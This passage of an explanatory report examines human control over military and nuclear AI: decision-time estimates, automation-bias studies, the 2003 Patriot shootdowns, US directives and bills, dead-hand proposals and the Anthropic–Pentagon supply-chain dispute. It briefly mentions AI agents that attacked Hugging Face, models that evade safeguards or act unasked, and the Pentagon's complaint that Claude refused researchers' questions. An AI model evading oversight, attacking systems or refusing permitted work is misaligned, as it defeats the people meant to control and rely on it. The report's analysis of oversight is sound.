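The commander in that example is formally in control because she still approves every strike, but the agents made much of the decision before the file reached her, and she can't see that from her screen.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, described this difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always correct it. He cited draughts programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of learning, could beat the people who had programmed them.

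Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything such a machine did. But a fast machine may finish its task before they understand what it is doing, and by then it is too late to intervene, even if they had a working way to stop it.

An operator also has to know when to stop the machine. Wiener compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. If a machine handles data faster than its operator can follow, he may have a working off switch and not know that he should press it.

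Wiener thought that learning machines might one day launch the weapons in a nuclear war. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, so their designers would have to train them on war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival for "a nominal victory on points". Payne's 2026 games had a scoring rule of this kind, which rewarded the more severe move with territory.

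Speed alone does not take control away from people. A fuse cuts the current before anyone notices a fault, yet people remain in control because its designers could decide in advance exactly what it should do and test thousands of fuses, and because a fuse that blows needlessly does little harm. A nuclear alarm meets none of these conditions.

### Four conditions for control

Wiener's argument suggests three things that a person needs in order to control a fast machine, and military command adds authority to the list:

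- time to examine a recommendation before it takes effect
- independent information, meaning evidence that has not passed through the same software
- understanding of what the software does and how it tends to fail
- authority to refuse, including a safe outcome if she does not answer at all

A person who lacks any one of these four conditions may get little use from the others. For example, a second radar doesn't help an officer who has no time to look at it. In June 1980, the officers at Strategic Air Command met all four reasonably well. In 1983, Petrov had some authority and a healthy distrust of his equipment, but he had no independent data until it was almost too late.

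In September 2026, witnesses made a similar argument before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. In Ukraine, she said, AI had cut the time taken for some decisions from hours to minutes.

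The commission opened the hearing with a case from Iraq. In 2004, Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Kirkuk, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had information that a file listing "vehicle, machine gun, firing" would have left out, and his soldiers obeyed his order.

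The hearing also covered the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. US military investigators thought US forces had probably carried it out. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and had been part of the same compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether the Maven targeting system had helped to pick the school. The Pentagon had not released its findings by the time of the hearing, so there is no public evidence on whether it did.

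If an out-of-date record was the cause, it could have misled a person as easily as a program. A reviewer who checked the recommendation only against that record would have found that they matched, but one who searched outside the target file might have found the school's website.

### Minutes in a nuclear alarm

Time is the easiest of the four conditions to quantify. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) gives a flight time of about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and about 15 minutes for one launched from a submarine. The president has only part of that time to decide, because other steps must happen before and after the decision.

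Bruce Blair, the specialist who was uneasy about Perimeter, had once been a US missile launch officer. He estimated that satellites detect a launch within about a minute and that NORAD's staff then have up to three minutes for a first assessment. He thought land-based missiles leave their silos about five minutes after the president gives an order. Little has been published about how long it takes to get the president and his advisers on the line and brief him, so the table's figure of two to five minutes is an assumption.

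| Step (minutes) | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| NORAD assesses it | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Officers reach and brief the president | 2–5 | 2–5 |
| Order goes out and US missiles launch | 5 | 5 |
| **Left for the decision** | **16–20** | **1–5** |

The submarine column fits Lowther and McGiffin's statement that a president may have "at most, six minutes". The land-based column gives more time, but it doesn't allow for waiting for radar. If a missile from Russia takes ten minutes to rise into the radars' view, and the conference starts only then, the president has 10 to 13 minutes left. An enemy could also fire submarine missiles at Washington first, which would leave the president only the time in the submarine column. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer at the research organisation RAND who thought a hypersonic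 cruise missile might arrive in six minutes, which is less time than the steps other than the president's decision take.

All of this assumes that the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before the enemy can destroy them. Submarines at sea can fire later. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says that launching on warning leaves only minutes, but other nuclear decisions could take days or weeks (Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

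Suppose AI software cuts NORAD's assessment and the president's briefing to one minute each. The steps around the decision would then take 8 minutes instead of 10 to 14, and a president facing a submarine-launched missile would have 7 minutes to decide instead of 1 to 5. Software can't slow the missile or make it rise above the radar horizon sooner, so nearly all the time saved has to come from the steps in which people now check the data and explain it to each other.

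### What an AI summary would decide

When software writes the president's summary of an attack warning, it also determines which facts he sees. For example, he might read that an attack is probable, with 93% confidence, that four missiles are heading for the east coast, and that one of three responses fits best. He would not know that data from one sensor conflicted with the warning, or that the satellite that detected the missiles had mistaken a fire for a missile a week earlier, unless the summary included these facts.

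Christopher Ford, a former State Department official for arms control, argues in New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that a president with a handful of minutes already can't weigh the options properly without AI. He says an AI tool could help by showing the president the likely military and civilian damage from each option, including options tailored to the situation.

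Ford is right that no staff could work out those consequences by hand in time, and specialists could test this part of the software beforehand against slower calculations. It is much harder to test whether the software can tell if an attack is real, because nobody has examples of real attacks. A tool that only compares the consequences of responses would therefore carry less risk than one that also interprets the alarm. But even a list of responses can push a president towards acting if "wait" isn't on it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options generated by algorithms.

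The problem is still mostly in the future. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that nuclear operations are a lower priority for now. But intelligence analysis also informs nuclear decisions, so AI can influence a president even if no one has put it into the nuclear command system.

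### How often people follow a wrong machine

Even a person with enough time and information may not use them. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. When the aid did not flag a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments showed the mistake and the researchers had told them the instruments were always right.

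Experienced airline pilots made the same error in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. The pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The other instruments showed no fire, but every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down. About two-thirds of them later remembered other signs of fire that had never been there.

A second person may not help much in catching a computer's mistakes. Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that crews of two were as likely as individuals to miss events the computer missed and to follow its wrong advice. Nuclear forces require two people for many actions, which guards against one of them acting alone but gives much less protection against a computer error if both are reading the same screen.

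The effect is not always this large. In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard and colleagues combined studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. People can also trust machines too little. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little relied on it too much, and those with more were less prone to either error.

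There is strong evidence of automation bias, but nobody knows how large it would be in a nuclear alarm. Students in a simulator have little at stake, and a general who expects false alarms might be far more suspicious than they are. Experiments support some remedies. In one, warning people about the bias reduced the number who followed wrong advice, but not the number who overlooked problems the computer had missed. In another, people checked more carefully when they knew they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions.

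### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. Such a missile would have been heading for the Patriot crew. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

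The British inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for that kind of missile were too broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was probably not working. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew couldn't easily ask other units what they saw. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

After this, US crews took more care to keep their launchers from firing automatically. On 2 April, a battery's computer showed what looked like a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers in case they had to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers was enough to fire them. The apparent missile was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

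Automation bias explains only part of these cases, though many people cite them as examples of it. The crew that fired on the Tornado had very little time and almost no independent information, so even a sceptical crew might have fired. In the F/A-18 case, a person gave an order without understanding what it would do in that mode. She still had the authority to refuse, but the system could act without her approval.

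Patriot crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign, and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If a computer wrongly classified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The Board found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

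Patriot protected people on the ground from missiles that slower, manual fire might have missed. It may therefore be reasonable to give a battery's crew an automatic mode, as long as they know when it is on and use it only when few friendly aircraft are in the sky.

### What the American rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on weapons with autonomous functions is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that the people who command or operate these weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate", set a minimum time for making that judgment, or require that it draw on independent information. The US government has explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment need not mean manual control of each shot.

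There are good reasons for this flexibility. A rule that gave every operator two minutes to decide would make Phalanx useless, because its targets arrive in seconds. But the same flexibility lets an office call almost any arrangement appropriate. The directive also requires senior officials to give autonomous weapons a special review, but it exempts certain defences that people supervise, such as those protecting bases and ships from sudden, large-scale attacks.

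The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves another gap, because it covers only weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after a person switches them on. If a program proposes a target and a commander approves it, the commander counts as having selected it, however little she knew about it. Software like Maven can therefore shape thousands of strikes without meeting the definition.

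The rule may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about the risks of a rapid update, including any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell on 3 September, but Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the rule in its report on that month's hearing.

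The U.S. Congress adopted a separate policy for nuclear weapons in its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Under that policy, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

Section 1638 refers to the "execution" of the president's decisions, which clearly covers later steps such as officers turning keys but doesn't clearly cover how the president reaches a decision. Software could therefore assess the alarm and rank the responses while people carried out every later step by hand. The section also uses the word "should" and sets no test, penalty or reporting duty. It doesn't define "positive human actions", so a lawyer could argue that switching on an automatic launch system is one, though this would defeat much of the point of the policy.

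In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the US government made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The promise covers warning and briefing the president, but having a person read out a computer's summary might satisfy it.

### Making human control operational

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that states have no shared definition of human control. The magazine Arms Control Today discussed the same problem in November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements between states that would turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

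Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, proposes that states build "firebreaks" into their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use that a human has not approved. Early-warning AI would have no physical connection to launch authority. AI would not choose targets for nuclear war plans or revise them during a war. States would report regularly to a group of experts on the AI in their command systems, and would give up plans that depend on prompt retaliation.

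A physical gap between warning software and launch equipment would stop a program from launching missiles by itself, and inspectors could check for it more easily than they could check a model's behaviour. However, a person could still believe a false warning and act on it. In June 1980, the false missile counts could not launch anything, but officers who saw them still sent crews to start the bombers' engines. Keeping AI out of target selection would protect the president's list of options, but planners would lose a tool that might help them find plans that kill fewer civilians.

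Giving up prompt retaliation would do the most for human control, because it removes the deadline. A president who doesn't have to launch the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed can wait for radar to confirm an attack, and if necessary for the first explosion. This is also the hardest proposal to get a government to accept, because the government would have to risk losing those missiles and convince its rivals that enough others would survive.

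Another proposal, in War on the Rocks, is to set a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. This would force governments to state how much risk they accept, but they could never confirm from experience that a system met the limit. If a system runs for T years without an accident, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/T. Showing that the risk is below one in 100,000 a year would therefore take about 300,000 years without an accident. Engineers would instead have to estimate the risk from tests of the parts and from simulations, which depend on what their builders thought to include.

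### Would better warning software prevent errors?

Supporters of AI in warning systems argue that a model trained on years of satellite data could learn to recognise many of the physical causes of past false alarms, such as the moon and sunlight on clouds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that AI could process large amounts of satellite and radar data and so give leaders more time. Herbert Lin, who criticised SDI's software in the 1980s, also sees uses for AI in nuclear planning and maintenance, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) puts reducing catastrophic risk ahead of efficiency.

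Better software would almost certainly reduce false alarms from known causes. Whether it would reduce the risk of war depends on how people respond to the alarms that remain. In the earlier example, a warning system raised a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and a real attack had a chance of 1 in 100,000 a day. Suppose new software cuts false alarms to one in 10,000 days:

share of alarms that are real = 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

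The share of real alarms has risen from 1% to 9%, but ten out of eleven are still false. The officers also see one about every 27 years instead of every three, so most of them will never have handled one. If they used to believe 5% of false alarms and now believe 50%, because the software has been right for so long, the gain has disappeared:

before: 1/1,000 × 5% = 1 in 20,000 days

after: 1/10,000 × 50% = 1 in 20,000 days

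A tenfold rise in trust is a severe assumption, and the software might well improve decisions. But a government can't tell whether it does by testing the software alone. It has to test officers using the software, and give them enough realistic false alarms in training to keep them suspicious.

AI could avoid much of this problem if a model looked only for reasons to doubt an alarm, for example by matching a flash with a known pattern of sunlight, while the existing system continued to raise alarms. If the model found a reason, the officers would look again at the raw data. This could still lead them to dismiss a real attack, but a president with surviving submarines could retaliate later, whereas he could not recall a missile launched on a false alarm.

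### The case for an automated response

In a 2019 article, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, argue that the president may soon have too little time to decide. They suggest that the United States may need an AI system that detects an attack, picks a response from options the president has approved in advance, and orders it. They think that an enemy who expects to kill or paralyse the leadership might be tempted to attack, and that a guaranteed response would remove the temptation.

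They present this as one of four options and admit problems with all of them. In the other three, the United States would build forces that can survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence shows that an enemy is preparing to strike, or threaten its rivals with equally short warning in the hope of a treaty. They acknowledge that AI fails often and that a model can't learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program can learn the board game Go.

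Five years later, they described the design in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after taking office, the president would review many possible attacks with his advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only process warnings faster and remind him of his earlier choice. In a crisis, he could switch it to automatic mode and tell the enemy he had done so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and if they did not, a person would step in.

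The best part of this plan is the preparation. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, and would have to make the decision for the first time during a real attack. A president who had spent days on the options in peacetime would understand them far better. But exercises and manual mode could provide this benefit without an automatic launch system.

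The president can plan his response to an attack in advance, but he can't judge whether a particular signal is an attack until it arrives. In automatic mode, software would make that judgement. It would do so during a crisis, when an enemy might be jamming sensors or firing conventional missiles, and when the data would least resemble the software's training data. If the algorithms disagreed, the person who stepped in would have only the remaining minutes to decide.

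Perimeter let a Soviet leader wait for actual explosions, whereas the American system would act on a warning of attack, which also weakens the comparison between the two. The American system would keep the greatest danger of the present arrangement, a launch in response to a false alarm, and remove the person who might recognise the mistake.

Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a small risk of accident is worth taking if it prevents a war. This is a serious argument. To quantify it, suppose a severe crisis lasts 30 days, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each day, or about 3% in total.

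| Chance of a false launch per day | Over 30 days | Share of attacks that automatic mode must deter to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

If satellites and radar almost never make the same mistake, automatic mode would only need to deter one attack in a thousand. If a crisis makes shared mistakes a hundred times as likely, automatic mode would need to deter one in ten, beyond those the submarines already deter. Nobody has measured either figure, so the president would be guessing how the sensors behave in conditions that have never occurred.

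Other states could also automate their nuclear threats to force concessions, as Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz pointed out in War on the Rocks. They gave more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. When the threat was automated, the public were about 13% more likely to believe it and the MPs about 9% more likely to support backing down, according to the Bulgarian news report *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни* from Fakti.bg.

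These results support Lowther and McGiffin's claim that automation makes a threat more believable. They also suggest that Russia could gain from making such threats itself, or from pretending to have a system it hasn't built. The effects were moderate, and a survey can't show what a parliament would do in a real crisis.

NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* judges automated retaliation too risky to use. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, likewise argued that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". That is the better conclusion for a country with submarines that can survive a first strike. The case for automation would be stronger for a state with a few vulnerable missiles and no submarines, but such a state would probably also have fewer sensors to catch a false alarm.

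## Who oversees computing power held by the military?

Congress and the public would argue about a plan to automate nuclear retaliation. But they may never hear of the smaller decisions that make armed forces depend on computers, such as an office's decision to give a headquarters a new AI model or a government lawyer's decision that a particular use of it is legal.

An overseer has to be able to find out about decisions about military computing power and stop the bad ones. The United States publishes more about its oversight arrangements than other military powers do. There, the president and his staff, Congress, the courts, and the companies that supply the technology all have some of this ability.

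### The president's memorandum

President Trump set the main policy on 5 June 2026 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced a memorandum from President Biden. The new memorandum covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Trump told them to adopt the most advanced commercial AI models quickly, buy from several suppliers and test what they buy. He also gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for access to advanced computing, including new high-security facilities and a range for testing AI.

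The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for using AI lawfully. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and results and take corrective action.

Under the memorandum's most disputed clause, no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable, because a supplier that could switch off a targeting system during a war could veto the operation. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can make exceptions for up to a year but must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

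Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the policy for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He thinks holding commanders responsible is the right approach, but he doubts that people will trust this administration to do so.

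Vinh Nguyen, who led work on responsible AI at the National Security Agency, says that under Biden's policy, a civilian standards body tested the most advanced models if the companies agreed. Under Trump's policy, Nguyen says, the national security agencies do their own testing and make it a term of the contract. Their testers can examine secret uses that a civilian body might never see, but they work for the same leaders who want the systems in service quickly.

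The privacy group EPIC was more critical, accusing the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but it lets the executive decide initially what is lawful and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Someone who thought an agency had broken the rules would first have to find out what it had done, then sue under another law. Part of the policy is also in a classified annex.

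The president can stop almost any military use of AI, and his staff can get access to almost any secret, but they can't act as a check on him.

### A task force and a renamed office

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. An executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as the official name for AI. Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, leads the force. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists the other members as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

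The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, but it is not a conventional regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Trump's announcement does not give it the power to halt a military project. Unlike an ordinary regulator, Clayton and Michael should have little trouble learning about secret programmes, but they would also be assessing agencies they help to run.

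The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, manages the Maven Smart System, which proposes targets to commanders. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, while earlier versions also named other officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not say who runs Maven. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer does, and that several other senior posts were empty.

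The names may be missing for an innocent reason, and their absence doesn't show that nobody is in charge. Offices often reorganise, foreign spies are interested in the people who run such programmes, and Stanley said that existing work would continue without interruption. But Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent, "Who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." The memorandum relies on holding particular people responsible, and outsiders can't easily do that without knowing who they are.

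The Pentagon also has an inspector general, who can demand records and interview staff with access to secrets. The inspector general is probably the best internal check on misuse because the job doesn't depend on getting new systems into service. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's.

### What Congress can see and stop

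Congress has the most control over programmes that need new money every year. Officials have to defend their request before the defence subcommittees, which can cut it, attach conditions, or forbid spending on a particular use. An office that ignores a condition has to ask the same subcommittees for money the next year.

Secrecy makes oversight harder. The Pentagon describes classified programmes in annexes that only certain members of Congress and staff can read, and its officials answer questions about them in closed hearings. For the most sensitive programmes, the law lets the defence secretary inform only the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees, at most about a dozen people. They can try to block funding, but they can't warn the public or ask an outside specialist whether a model is likely to fail.

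A large computer is difficult to hide completely. A machine like El Capitan needs a building, power lines and cooling, so its cost is recorded somewhere even if its purpose isn't. But giving an existing model a new task, such as ranking targets, may cost almost nothing. Congress could therefore scrutinise every data centre the Pentagon builds and still miss the decision that gave a computer real influence over the use of force.

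The Pentagon sought one-time funding for its AI computing through reconciliation, and such funding creates a different problem. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, House appropriators objected that reconciliation has a different timetable from the yearly bills and goes through different committees. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee also argues against relying on "one-time infusions of cash alone".

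Reconciliation also makes it hard to attach rules to the money. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a senator can object to any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and the Senate then needs 60 votes to keep it. The rule would allow a clause that buys GPUs, but probably not one that requires a person to examine the evidence for each target. Congress could therefore fund the machines with few rules on their use, though it would keep some leverage through the yearly budgets for running them.

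Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the reconciliation bill was at a dead end by late November. In early December, Russell Vought, the president's budget director, said the White House would look for "different vehicles" for the money, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

After the midterm elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and can usually issue subpoenas. This should make it easier to question officials about programmes like Maven. Passing new limits over the president's objections will be harder, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

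### The unfinished rules of 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence policy bill contains the proposed rules that bear most directly on human control. It keeps the Pentagon's existing phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but adds practical requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The system would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and give operators enough data to monitor it.

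The records could be the most useful part. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could use them to find out whether software had proposed the target and what information it had used. The "logic" would still be hard to establish, because records from a trained model can include the image it received and the label and confidence score it gave, but not a reason that an investigator could read.

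The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee's text would also prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is firmer than the "should" in section 1638, the current policy, but it would still allow AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed banning that in a separate bill. The text's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in some other Democratic proposals. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. Democratic leaders wrote most of the language, and the Republican majority accepted it.

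The House bill would create a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Senate committee wants a similar database that would include near misses. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. GAO and Congress, for example, learned a great deal from NORAD's false alarms. Incident reporting probably has the best chance of becoming law because both proposals include it.

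The House passed its bill narrowly on 22 July. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version a week earlier because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily, so none of these rules was law yet.

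In October, Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed a bill on the companies that supply AI. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its requirements for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million:

- They would tell the Pentagon who has access to a model's weights and training, and how they protect them.
- They would report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked.
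- They would have 72 hours to report a serious security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.
- They would have seven days to report worrying behaviour once they knew it was material.
- They would confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

These requirements would have helped a Pentagon official who wanted to know whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the same model family as those on military networks. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, so it would learn more about its suppliers while outsiders would learn no more about the Pentagon itself. The senators also introduced the bill late. If Congress does not pass it by early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

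The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo from early December that sets deadlines for establishing it. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a command of this kind, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for it in the final bill is doubtful. The Pentagon aims to have the command in place by October 2027 and wants Congress to let the command buy equipment, much as a military service does. Lawmakers can therefore limit the command by withholding that power, even if they can't stop the Pentagon from planning it.

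### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers have a kind of influence that Congress lacks, because they can refuse to sell. In July 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

The negotiations failed in February 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and issued the formal decision on 3 March. The label lets the Pentagon bar a company's products from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it. Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to fight the decision in two courts.

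The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a model that might refuse to work during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. There is also a democratic case for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out a company's executives. If every supplier set its own limits on lawful operations, commanders could find a tool they had trained with unavailable for a mission.

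Anthropic argued that the label was punishment for speaking publicly about how the government should use AI. It also argued that the laws were meant for suppliers with malicious intentions, and that the Pentagon had not shown that Anthropic had any. The general case for a company's limits is that "lawful" may offer little protection when the law is old or unclear and government lawyers interpret it in secret. But a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can go to another seller, as the Pentagon did in May, when it made agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their models on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

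In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was both unlawful and unconstitutional retaliation, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also decided that Hegseth had acted because the negotiations failed, not because of what the company had said, and that the law did not require malice. The dissenting judge thought it did.

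The appeals court considered only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it interpreted unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It did not find that Claude had endangered an operation.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, which it says exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials, who served under presidents of both parties, call the Pentagon's process a sham because Hegseth announced his decision before completing the required review (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no broad legal question for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge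 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

For now, the appeals court's ruling stands. Contractors may have to identify and report where they use Claude in government work, and stop using it there if the Pentagon tells them to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm openly critical of the ruling, warns that the same reasoning could apply to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone. The government kept using its version of Claude after the designation, although the court described that use as limited.

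The Pentagon has a strong case for preferring suppliers that accept its terms. Its case for applying a label that also restricts what other companies use is weaker, because it could have ended its own contract without the label.

The dispute also shows that a supplier has to trust the government to respect the contract, because it normally can't see how its model is used on a classified network. The company can train the model to refuse certain tasks, but the purpose of a request is often unclear from the request itself. A request to match faces against a list of names looks much the same whether the list contains enemy officers or people who attended a protest. Once the weights are on a government server, the company has few ways to enforce its limits other than withholding the next version.

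### Could AI help a few people seize power?

Anthropic's two limits concern tasks that have traditionally needed many people. To watch millions of its citizens, a government needs officials to read the files, and to use force against them, it needs soldiers to obey orders. Some of these officials and soldiers may refuse. In August 1991, the plotters who tried to take over the Soviet Union ordered elite troops to prepare to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops' commanders refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

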